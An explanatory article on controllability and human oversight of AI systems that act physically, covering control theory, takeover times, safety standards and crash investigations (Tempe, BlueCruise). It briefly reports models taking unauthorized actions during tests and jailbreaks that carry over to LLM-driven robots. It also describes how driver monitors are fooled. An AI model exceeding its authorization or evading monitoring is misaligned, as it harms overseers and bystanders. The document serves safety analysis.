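# Controllability and the measurement of human oversight in AI systems that act in the physical world

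## What it means to control a machine that acts in the world

An AI system acts in the physical world when its output moves something, such as a car's brakes, a drone's rotors, a factory robot's arm or a missile launcher. Controllability is the degree to which a person can observe such a system's state, change what it does and bring it to a safe state in the time available. Human oversight depends on controllability and consists of monitoring the system in operation and intervening when it errs. According to *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), the risks are particularly high where AI acts directly on its physical surroundings, as in transport, manufacturing and weapons.

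No instrument measures controllability directly, so each field uses its own proxies, such as the seconds a driver takes to regain control, the number of vehicles per remote operator, or the distance a robot travels after someone presses the stop button. How well these proxies measure control depends on what control consists of, and engineers have had an exact answer to a narrow version of that question since the 1960s.

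### Controllability and observability in control theory

Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics that deals with steering systems, usually with feedback from sensors. Rudolf Kalman introduced controllability and observability to the field in the early 1960s, as *Observability and Controllability of Nonlinear Networks* (2013) recounts. Both concern a system's state, the list of numbers that, together with its inputs, determine what it will do next. For a car on a straight road, these numbers are position and speed. A system is controllable if, for any two states, some input drives it from the first to the second in finite time. It is observable if one can work out its state from a finite record of its inputs and sensor readings.

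Controllability and observability each have an exact test in linear systems. The motion of a linear system is dx/dt = Ax + Bu and its sensor readings are y = Cx, where x is the state, which has n components, and u is the input. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, meaning that n of its columns are linearly independent, so the input can move the system to any state. It is observable exactly when the matrix that stacks C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

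In the car example, with acceleration as the input, B is (0, 1) and AB is (1, 0). These vectors are independent, so the car is controllable, even though the pedals directly change only its speed and its position changes as a result. If the car's only sensor is a speedometer, C is (0, 1) and CA is (0, 0). The matrix they form has rank one, so the car is unobservable, and no record of its speed, however long, is enough to determine where it started. If the sensor measures position instead, the car is observable, because its speed can be calculated from a series of positions.

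*Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) explains that a system that fails the controllability test can be fixed by adding an actuator, and one that fails the observability test by adding a sensor. Sensors matter to control as much as actuators do, because feedback control needs reliable real-time estimates of the state. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) warns that feedback control may be impossible if the system is unobservable.

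The theorem guarantees that a suitable input exists, but not that the supervisor will find it, and "finite time" may mean a tenth of a second or a week. The rank test also assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large, whereas real brakes have a maximum force. A car at 50 km/h whose brakes deliver 8 m/s² needs at least 1.7 seconds to stop, whatever the driver does. Finally, the test gives only a yes or no answer. *Coarse graining and control theory model reduction* allows for an intuitive degree of controllability, high where a small push produces a large response, but this measures how strongly inputs affect the machine. Oversight depends on whether a particular person, with a particular screen and brake, can get the machine to safety soon enough.

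### The ISO/IEC specification

In April 2024 the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a technical specification that applies both ideas to AI. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200) requires a controllable system to present its states to a controller in a form that lets the controller control it, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes.

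ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. It makes oversight possible but doesn't ensure that anyone is overseeing the system. Under TS 8200, the controller can be any authorized external agent, human or not, so a robot controlled only by another computer program could count as controllable with no person involved.

The specification covers four areas: state observability and state transition; the process and cost of transferring control; reaction to uncertainty during the transfer; and verification and validation.

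ISO/IEC define a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including uncertain ones, so a machine whose condition nobody can establish counts as unsafe even while it stands still. Safety in this sense is separate from success. ISO/IEC give the example of a credit system that blocks a loan because of a wrong prediction, which fails at its task without becoming unsafe. For machines that move, the worry is the reverse case, in which a robot carries out its program exactly while a person is in the way. A change of state can also take time to settle, as when a car speeds up and its stability systems adjust to the new conditions. ISO/IEC concede that unidentified states can always exist in deep learning, because nobody can determine in advance everything that such a model may output, so the observability of an AI system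 is never quite complete in theory.

A transfer of control is a handover of control points, which are the switches, functions or signal receivers through which someone can act on the system. The handover changes who may act, but the new controller must still act. A driver who has put both hands back on the wheel has received the control points, but the car may still not go where it should. Every transfer also takes time and energy and involves some complexity, and ISO/IEC says all three should stay within reasonable limits.

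During a handover, the machine may be partway through a manoeuvre, and the person may not know what it was about to do or whether the last command arrived. In the extreme case, the system is in what ISO/IEC call the out of control state, in which it can no longer receive or execute instructions, for instance because communication has broken off.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 treats the effectiveness of control as testable and has clauses on functional testing, non-functional testing and retrospective validation. No general specification could set how fast a handover of control must be, because one that is fast enough for a laboratory pipette would be too slow for a car.

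### Before, during or after the action

A person who oversees a machine can approve each action before it happens, monitor actions as they happen with the power to veto them, or review them afterwards. Many deployments mix the three. They differ in what happens by default if the person does nothing. A machine that needs approval waits, while one subject to a veto carries on. Under review, the machine has already acted, so the reviewer can only prevent later mistakes.

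Approval is in principle the strongest of the three, but it demands a lot of attention. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of AI agents in software and in the physical world, point out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level detail, while someone who sees every step may miss the important one among hundreds. People asked to approve everything may start approving without looking.

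A veto takes less effort per action but more vigilance overall. The supervisor has to notice the problem unprompted, and people who only watch an automated process tend to get out of practice and lose track of what it is doing. A veto also has to come in time to change the outcome. Zhu and Cai make the same point about approval, noting that if a system takes an irreversible action before asking, the person has been notified but has no control over the outcome.

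*Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists what a person needs for meaningful human control, whatever their role is called: an understanding of the system's capabilities and limits, usable information, the authority to intervene, and enough time to act. The term "meaningful human control" is best known from the debate on weapons. According to the team, even an override with a prominent button offers little practical control if it cannot bring the machine to a safe state in the time available.

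Human intervention can also cause harm. A remote operator who misreads a camera image might stop a car on a railway crossing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar on human oversight, counts oversight as effective when it reduces both the risks from the AI and the risks that human intervention introduces.

### How motion differs from text

A chatbot's operator can hold back an answer for a second or a week before it has any effect. The operator can filter the answer, show it to a reviewer or delete it, and nothing happens in the meantime. When an AI system drives a car in traffic, the car's surroundings keep moving while a reviewer thinks, and withholding the next command is also a choice about what the car does next.

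Physical effects are often irreversible as well. Software engineers can restore an earlier snapshot of a program, but Zhu and Cai note that there is no general physical equivalent, because materials deform, spill, wear or react. ISO/IEC advise particular care over side effects that nobody can undo, such as those in material processing and manufacturing. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, give the example of a peacekeeping robot that mistakenly hurts a passer-by. Unlike the damage that biased text can do over time, the harm from the robot's error is immediate and permanent.

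Stopping a machine that acts in the world can cause harm, whereas discarding a draft answer usually does not. A walking robot may fall over when its power is cut, and a robot arm may drop what it is holding. The Shanghai team therefore treats a generic emergency shutdown as a possible hazard, and recommends controlled deceleration, brakes or continued support of the load where the mechanics call for it. For the same reason, engineers sort machine stops into categories, and designers of automated vehicles specify a stable end state, called the minimal risk condition, for a car that cannot continue.

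Finally, the overseer of a distant machine sees it through sensors and a communication link. Someone reading a chatbot's answer can see all of it, but a remote operator has only camera images from certain angles and can easily underestimate how old they are. The Shanghai team gives the example of a model that computes an action in only 5 milliseconds, but from an image that has waited 100 milliseconds in a queue, so the action may be useless. Operators can also misjudge what has happened to their commands. The team distinguishes between commands that a system has generated, sent, received, acknowledged and physically carried out, because an operator who confuses these stages may believe a valve is closed when the record shows only that it was told to close.

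The contrast between text and action has limits, because a language model with tools can also do things that no reviewer can reverse, such as sending a payment, deleting a database or placing a non-refundable order. Zhu and Cai cite an Anthropic report from August 2026 on unreleased models that took unauthorized actions on the live internet during tests, some of them in a test environment that an outside party had misconfigured. The report establishes that the boundaries failed in those tests and gives no rate for ordinary use, but it is enough to show that "text" and "action" are poor names for the two categories. Zhu and Cai prefer to ask how closely a system is coupled to its environment, on a scale that runs from resettable simulations through live online services to shared social and physical settings. On that scale, a short command to a hospital's computer may rank above a robot arm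 in a cage. Physical motion is still different because physics, rather than a designer, determines how fast events happen.

### The time condition

That pace gives the most useful single test of control. For an intervention to prevent harm,

time to detect + time to decide + time to transmit + time to stop < time to harm.

Time to harm is the time from the first sign of a dangerous action to the point at which nobody can prevent the harm. In a collision, that point is the impact, because the time the machine takes to stop is already counted in the time needed to intervene.

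The Shanghai team breaks the machine's part of this sum into the time for sensing, encoding the observation, sending it, computing a response, sending the response back, decoding it and starting the actuator. The total must be shorter than a deadline set by the physical process. The team's formula covers only the time until the actuator starts to move. A measure of oversight must cover the time until the machine is safe, and must add the time a person takes to decide to the step where the formula includes only computation.

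Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) on a dry road, and its brakes slow it by 8 m/s². Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, or about 12 metres. If a remote operator takes an assumed 1.5 seconds to notice a danger and press the brake, and the link adds an assumed 0.5 seconds, the car travels about 28 metres before it starts to brake. With an automatic onboard brake that reacts in 0.2 seconds, it travels less than 3 metres before braking starts.

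| Who brakes | Speed | Delay | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote person | 50 km/h | 2.0 s | 28 m | 12 m | 40 m |
| Onboard brake | 50 km/h | 0.2 s | 3 m | 12 m | 15 m |
| Remote person | 25 km/h | 2.0 s | 14 m | 3 m | 17 m |

Metres are a better unit than seconds here. Braking delays a car's arrival, so comparing the time it needs to stop with the time an unbraked car would take to arrive is stricter than necessary.

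If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the onboard brake stops the car with 10 metres to spare. Under the remote person's control, the car reaches the pedestrian at the full 50 km/h because braking has not yet begun. If the pedestrian steps out 35 metres ahead, the remote person can slow the car, but it still reaches the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. Better brakes would not help much, since more than two thirds of the remote person's 40-metre stopping distance passes before the brakes engage. A faster link would help a little, but even with no link delay the car would need 33 metres to stop.

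The example makes favourable assumptions about both the human and the onboard brake. It leaves out the time the person spends looking at another screen, and it assumes that the danger is easy to see on camera. However fast the brake reacts, it can stop in 15 metres only if its sensors recognize the pedestrian. If they mistake a shadow for an obstacle, the sudden braking endangers the traffic behind.

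### Control through limits

When a machine can cause harm faster than any person can react, the protection has to be part of the machine. The Shanghai team also concludes that, in an emergency, local protection must act within the required response time without waiting for a user's decision. The team's design separates proposing an action from permitting it. For example, a learned model may propose that a gripper continue to close. A simpler safety layer on the device checks the force, the joint position and the age of the command, and rejects the proposal if any of them is out of bounds. Permission can also run out on a timer, which the team calls a lease. If no fresh command arrives before the lease expires, for instance because the link is broken, the machine goes into a predefined safe state instead of continuing with its last instruction.

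A person controls such a system by setting its limits. In the third row of the table, a speed cap of 25 km/h cuts the remote person's total stopping distance from 40 metres to 17, almost as short as the onboard brake's at twice that speed. Someone who sets the cap a month in advance may do more to protect the pedestrian than someone who watches the camera at the time. A maximum force, a fenced area, a list of permitted operations and an expiry date on the permission to operate work in the same way. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. A computer runs the fast control loop with the machine, and a person programs the computer from time to time and receives information from it.

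The weakness of this form of control is that the limits must be right beforehand. Zhu and Cai observe that an instruction such as "run the experiment" does not specify the quantities of chemicals or which anomaly should lead to an evacuation, and argue that somebody must translate it into limits that a machine can enforce. They discuss the Model Hardware Standard, a common interface for laboratory and manufacturing equipment that Anthropic previewed in August 2026, in which each device carries a description of its enforced safety limits. Such an interface can pass the limits on to an AI agent, but it cannot work out the correct limits or ensure that the description is complete. A person who has set a wrong limit has only a couple of seconds to notice the error, as the remote driver does.

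### What a proxy measures

Controllability depends on what would happen if a person tried to intervene, across all the situations where that might be necessary. Because most of those situations are rare and some are too dangerous to stage, nobody can measure controllability directly. People instead measure a proxy, a quantity that is easier to obtain and that they expect to vary with controllability.

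Some proxies, such as stopping distance, describe only the machine. The Shanghai team lists many more, including the share of missed control deadlines, the age of commands on arrival, the rate of lost data packets and the outcome of power-loss tests. These proxies are the most precise because engineers can repeat the measurements under the same conditions. The results are the same whether the supervisor is alert, asleep or absent.

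Other measures describe the operator, such as the time from an alarm to a hand on the controls, the share of staged faults the operator notices, and mental workload. They account for the operator's response time, which is the slowest term in the time condition, but the results depend heavily on the set-up. A volunteer who knows that the experiment is about emergencies will probably react faster than the same volunteer in the fourth uneventful hour of a shift. A quick reaction can also be the wrong one.

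The last group of proxies measures the person and machine together by outcomes, such as whether they reached a safe state before harm occurred, how often a human had to take over, and how many vehicles one operator can handle before incidents go unattended. These proxies come closest to controllability, but they are the hardest to interpret. The number of interventions per kilometre falls when the car improves, but also when the supervisor stops paying attention or the company moves its cars to easier roads. To tell these causes apart, one also needs to know how many interventions there should have been.

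Zhu and Cai propose that evaluations of oversight measure detection, intervention quality, time, cognitive load and recovery outcome, instead of checking that an approval button exists. Their list covers both the person and the human-machine pair, but most published figures cover only one item on it. Zhu and Cai also give a clear example of a good proxy that is easy to misread. Kwa and colleagues rate an AI system by its "time horizon", the length of the tasks, in human working time, that it completes with 50% success. This is a reasonable measure of capability, but because it is given in hours, it can be mistaken for the time the system can safely be left unattended.

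For machines that can hurt people, the most informative tests are probably those that deliberately create an emergency. The Shanghai team recommends fault injection: the tester delays commands, drops data packets or cuts the power during a representative task, and records how long detection and intervention take and whether the robot reaches a state with acceptable remaining risk. This method covers only the faults that someone has anticipated, but with an operator in the test it would also measure the operator's performance and that of the operator and robot together.

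### Many machines, one model

A failure of control in a single machine harms whoever is nearby, but much larger harm is possible when many machines run the same model. Independent faults occur one at a time, so a small team of supervisors can handle them. A fault in a shared model, or in an update that reaches the whole fleet overnight, can appear in every machine that meets the triggering situation, possibly within the same minute. The time condition then has to hold for all of them together, and the term for human attention grows with the number of machines waiting for a supervisor.

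Perlo and colleagues describe two routes to a mass failure. The first is that robots that rely on large language models inherit the weaknesses of those models, including jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety rules. An attack that works on one robot may therefore work on others with the same software. Experiments on commercially available robots and driving assistants have demonstrated these inherited jailbreaks. The second route is an accident that spreads, and the example is hypothetical: a swarm of robots caught in a physical jam might run people over while trying to free itself. Neither case shows how likely a mass failure is, but if one remote person needs two seconds for one car, a hundred cars with the same fault need a hundred attentive people, or a limit built into every car beforehand.

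## Drivers who supervise their cars: takeover time and controllability classes

Car drivers are the most familiar supervisors of an AI system that acts in the physical world. Their duties depend on the car's level of automation. SAE International, an engineering association, publishes a scale of these levels that regulators have adopted. At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and must notice hazards and automation failures. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car does all the driving under certain conditions. Drivers may attend to something else but must take over when the car signals them to.

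International vehicle rules make the same distinction. Under the UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, the driver keeps responsibility and is expected to be in control at all times. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which perform the driving task instead of the driver on motorway-type roads (UK Vehicle Certification Agency, *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*).

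Takeover time is the time between a request or need for human control and the person having effective control. It is usually measured from an alert in a Level 3 car, but from when the need arises in a Level 2 car, which may give no alert.

### From the alert to stable control

A takeover on request begins with a sound, a light or a vibration. The driver looks up from whatever they were doing, puts their hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals, and works out which lane the car is in, how fast the traffic is moving and what triggered the request. The driver then decides what to do, brakes or steers, and makes corrections until the car is stable again.

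Researchers commonly measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input, because sensors can time eye, hand and control movements but not understanding. That input may come before the driver has understood the scene and always comes before the car is stable. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second and swerves into the next lane therefore has a shorter takeover time than one who looks in the mirror first. In an experiment with structured takeovers, Gold and colleagues found that drivers with less warning reacted sooner but handled the situation worse than drivers with more warning. Drivers coming out of automation also did worse than a control group that had been driving all along. Researchers have proposed many measures of takeover quality but have no standard set.

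### How long drivers take

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) noticed that most experiments concerned emergencies and that few looked at planned handovers, such as leaving a motorway at the right exit, which are more frequent. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, they therefore timed drivers under non-critical conditions. Their 26 participants, aged 20 to 52, drove a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a secondary task. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At 70 mph, a car covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 in the longer. With a secondary task, drivers responded more slowly and their times varied more.

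Nothing dangerous was happening, so a participant could finish reading a paragraph before taking over, and the 25.7 seconds doesn't show that anyone was unable to react faster. Planned handovers measure how quickly people choose to respond when they have time, while emergencies come closer to measuring how quickly they can respond. Designers need both figures, because drivers will also take their time when a car requests a planned handover near its exit. Eriksson and Stanton conclude that designers should accommodate differences between drivers and within the same driver, whereas the field had increasingly designed for the mean or median.

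The largest synthesis is by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, who collected mean takeover times from 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or higher. They compared conditions within studies and between them, and also fitted a statistical model that combined the two. All three methods agreed on what goes with a shorter mean time:

- a more urgent situation
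- no handheld device
- no secondary task that requires looking
- an earlier takeover in the same experiment
- an alert that the driver can hear or feel, as opposed to a purely visual one or none

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. They also found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover time rise together. This matters more for safety than the mean itself, because the delay grows most for drivers who were already slow. Suppose holding a phone doubled the mean from 3 seconds to 6 and the standard deviation from 1.5 to 3. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would then need 12 seconds instead of 6.

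Martens and Zhang (2020) discuss the same meta-analysis in a lecture, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, and warn that it pooled study means, so individual drivers may have taken much longer. Collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, so an average describes them badly. Martens and Zhang also note that the analysis covered takeover time but not takeover quality. An earlier takeover affects how long the next one takes, which limits how well these figures apply to the road, where a commuter may go months without one.

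### Ten seconds under Regulation 157

Regulation 157 sets a fixed transition time for automated lane keeping systems. When a system reaches the limit of what it can handle, it issues a transition demand, and any in-car display the driver was using for something else switches off. If the driver doesn't respond, the car may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the start of the demand. After a severe failure, it may begin at once. During the manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can override the system at any time.

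The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. In June 2022 the UN's vehicle regulation forum, WP.29, adopted an amendment, *UN R157* (2022), that raised the maximum to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². The car must therefore identify a planned event, such as the end of the permitted stretch of motorway, from more than half a kilometre away. In a sudden event, such as a lorry shedding its load, the driver won't have 10 seconds to take over, so the car has to brake or swerve by itself.

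At least one of Eriksson and Stanton's participants would have missed the 10-second limit, although an insistent alarm would probably have made that person respond sooner. The regulation accounts for slow drivers by requiring the car to stop itself if nobody responds in time. It can't as easily protect a driver who takes the wheel after four seconds without having understood the situation, because the system then hands over control and doesn't begin the automatic stop.

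### Controllability classes in ISO 26262

Car engineers classified controllability long before cars drove themselves. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a steering motor that turns without a command. It has four classes for how well drivers or other people at risk can avoid harm when a fault occurs. Engineers customarily attach the following percentages to these classes.

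| Class | Description | Share of people able to avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

Engineers combine this class with severity, which runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), and exposure, which runs from E0 (practically unheard-of driving situations) to E4 (everyday ones), to get an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). If any of the three classes is zero, no level is required. Otherwise, the level depends on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

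Suppose a steering fault at motorway speed could kill (S3) and the situation occurs on most trips (E4). If fewer than 90% of drivers could cope, the total is 10 and the steering system must meet level D. If the manufacturer can show that 99% would cope, the total is 8 and level B is enough. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to estimate drivers' ability generously, since a higher estimate lowers the standard the system must meet.

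The estimate also assumes that the driver is part of the control loop and always aware of the situation, because engineers developed this way of rating hazards for vehicles where that was true. A driver with both hands on the wheel feels an unwanted steering movement at once and resists it. The same fault could go from C1 to C3 in a Level 3 car whose driver is answering e-mail.

### Twenty drivers out of twenty

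Assigning a fault or a takeover to one of these classes requires estimating how many drivers would cope. The European industry developed procedures for this in three RESPONSE projects between 1998 and 2008. RESPONSE 3's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009) proposes methods for assessing risk and evaluating controllability in advanced driver assistance systems. In the usual test, 20 drivers without special training face the critical situation, and all 20 must cope with it.

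If a share *p* of all drivers can cope, the chance that 20 randomly chosen drivers all cope is *p*²⁰. For *p* = 0.85, that is about 0.039. If 85% of drivers or fewer could cope, all 20 would succeed less than 4% of the time, so a perfect score supports controllability of at least 85% at 95% confidence. The number of consecutive successes needed to support any other share is the smallest *n* for which *pⁿ* is below 0.05.

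| Share of drivers who can cope | Chance that 20 out of 20 succeed | Successes without failure needed to show this share |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 14 |
| 85% | 4% | 19 |
| 90% | 12% | 29 |
| 95% | 36% | 59 |
| 99% | 82% | 299 |

A perfect score from 20 drivers thus isn't enough to show that 90% of drivers can handle a system, the usual boundary for C2, let alone the 99% for C1. A system that one driver in ten can't handle still passes about one time in eight, and one that 99% of drivers can handle fails 18% of the time. If one of the 20 drivers fails, the test supports only the claim that at least about 78% of drivers can handle the system. A developer needs 46 drivers to show 90% despite one failure.

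The small test still reliably catches bad designs. A design that only 80% of drivers can handle has a 1% chance of passing, and engineers can combine the test with other evidence, such as measurements of how far the car drifts. The industry as a whole could also recruit a larger sample. L3Pilot's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022), the successor code for automated driving, came out of a European project in which more than 750 users tested 70 vehicles in seven countries. But each critical situation would require 299 drivers, and each driver is useful only once, because people who have already been through a takeover react faster the next time.

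The calculation also assumes that the volunteers are a random sample of the people who will face the situation, and that they are tested in the same condition those people will be in. Even 299 successes among sober volunteers at a test track would be weak evidence of how an owner would respond late at night, in the second year of ownership, while using a phone.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018 an experimental self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted its driving system to a Volvo SUV and put an employee in the driver's seat to intervene if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. The timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019),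 shows that the driving system and the employee were failing at the same time.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | First detects the pedestrian, classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
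| 1.2 | Recognizes an imminent collision, suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1.0 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Loses control to the operator | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The system had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept failing to predict where she was going.

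Uber deliberately built in the one-second suppression. It told investigators that it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it didn't alert her when the second began. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

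That left the operator as the main protection. According to the NTSB, the system first detected the pedestrian from about 107 metres away, and the operator had a clear line of sight to her at that point. At 44 mph, with 1.5 seconds to react and the braking police found the car could achieve on that road, the operator could have stopped in roughly 51 metres. The board concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

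The driver spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, once for 6.9 seconds. According to the content provider's records, her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her bag and that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no interaction near the time of the crash.

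The driver turned the wheel about a second after she looked up, which would count as quick in a takeover experiment. The failure was in detection, the first term of the time condition, which is left out when takeover time is measured from an alert.

Uber could measure her attention but rarely did. The inward-facing camera recorded every trip, and managers were supposed to review videos at random. The company told investigators that reviews were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It kept records only of reviews that found something, so it couldn't say how many it had made or what share of them caught a violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had received a performance award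 for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to a single operator. The company said that a new tablet had made logging simple enough for one person and that the change let it run more cars. Testing resumed in December 2018 with two people per car, a top speed of 25 mph, and a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

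### Why people stop watching

The board described the Tempe operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people who supervise a system that usually works stop checking it. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and the company's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Repeated uneventful trips can make looking away seem safe. NTSB's later *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites decades of research in several industries showing that people are poor at staying attentive while they monitor automation.

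According to the NTSB's summary of studies on public roads, drivers are also more likely to do other things, and look away from the road for longer, when a Level 2 system is active than when they drive themselves. They do this considerably more with later versions of the same manufacturer's system, which steer for longer without interruption, than with earlier ones. Drivers can therefore supervise a more capable system less well. In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, the share of owners comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer.

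### Ford BlueCruise and the driver camera

Because drivers' attention drifts, manufacturers monitor them. Older systems check for steering torque, small forces on the steering wheel that suggest someone is holding it. Newer ones point a camera at the driver's face. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, uses both in its hands-required mode. In hands-free mode, which works on certain mapped highways, it needs torque only for activation and then relies on the camera. The car gives an alert if the driver looks away from the road for 5 continuous seconds, but looking back for as little as 0.2 seconds resets the timer. If the driver ignores this alert and the ones that follow, the car slows down or stops.

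A driver could therefore look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and start again, watching the road 4% of the time without ever causing an alert. Something similar happened in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, when a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. In the last 5 seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each glance looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds respectively. The monitoring system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

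The system detected some of the driver's inattention and issued alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. He looked back at the road, but not for long enough to recognize a stopped car. The NTSB calculates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking elsewhere.

Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Ford in hands-free mode struck two stationary cars at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and killed their drivers. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol, and the camera had recorded her looking at the windshield for the last 5 seconds before the crash. A still image showed a rectangular object in her hand at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone at the top of the wheel. The system consistently classified his gaze as on the windshield, because the camera sits on the steering column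 and can't see what is between the top of the wheel and the road.

The car didn't brake or steer to avoid the collision in either crash. Above 65 mph, the cruise control in these cars is designed not to slow down for vehicles it has never detected moving. The automatic emergency brake, a separate system, didn't detect a hazard with enough confidence to act. Only the driver could still have prevented the collision, and the monitoring had misjudged the driver.

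Ford told the investigators that it made these choices because sensors at long range easily mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle, which would make the car brake on a motorway for no reason. Ford considers its balance between missed hazards and false alarms consistent with the rest of the industry, and wouldn't expect current emergency brakes that combine radar and camera to recognize a stationary car in such conditions. Its owner's manual states that drivers are responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times.

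The point about false braking is reasonable, and Uber made a similar argument about Tempe. But it justifies making the system less sensitive by relying on the driver to be more attentive, so it is only as strong as the evidence that the driver is attentive. The manual also doesn't mention that the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph, so even a conscientious reader wouldn't learn from it when to be most alert. The NTSB credits Ford for monitoring gaze as well as torque, which it considers better than monitoring torque alone, and for restricting hands-free driving to suitable roads.

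### Whether attention monitoring measures readiness

Steering torque is the weaker proxy because it shows only that something is pulling on the wheel, which may be a hand or a weight the driver has attached to fool the system. The IIHS tests for that trick. After a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB asked six manufacturers in 2017 to find a better method than torque alone. In a later crash that it investigated in Mountain View, California, the driver of a Level 2 car was playing a game on his phone.

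A camera records where the driver is looking, and better rules would fix some of BlueCruise's errors. For its top ratings, the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates the safety of new cars, requires an alert after the driver looks away for 3 seconds. It also limits repeated glances away from the road to a total of 10 seconds in any 30, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. By the NTSB's figures, the San Antonio driver exceeded that limit. Euro NCAP also requires the system to detect a phone held at the top of the wheel. The NTSB has recommended that US regulators require similar capabilities in all new Level 2 cars and that Ford revise its system.

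Under stricter rules, these monitors would still measure only gaze. The NTSB cites research by Victor and colleagues in which drivers saw the hazard but didn't act because they expected the car to deal with it. A perfect eye tracker would have correctly rated those drivers attentive. Ford's gaze monitor is also not designed to detect drowsiness or impairment, and the company's separate drowsiness detector relies on variations in steering, so it works only while the driver is steering. Attention monitoring is best understood as a test for one kind of unreadiness. A driver who fails it is almost certainly not ready to intervene, but passing it is much weaker evidence that a driver is ready.

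Some designs instead try to keep drivers involved by letting them share the steering. The car then holds the centre of the lane less exactly, and drivers become more engaged, apparently because they can feel that the system is imperfect. This works only with hands on the wheel, so hands-free systems cannot use it.

Crash records might show which approach works, but they are incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum for owners. US rules don't require cars to record whether a Level 2 system was active, and the main BlueCruise module in that car had saved nothing about the crash. The board has asked regulators to require cars to report crashes automatically and record Level 2 data.

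## California's disengagement reports and the rules that followed

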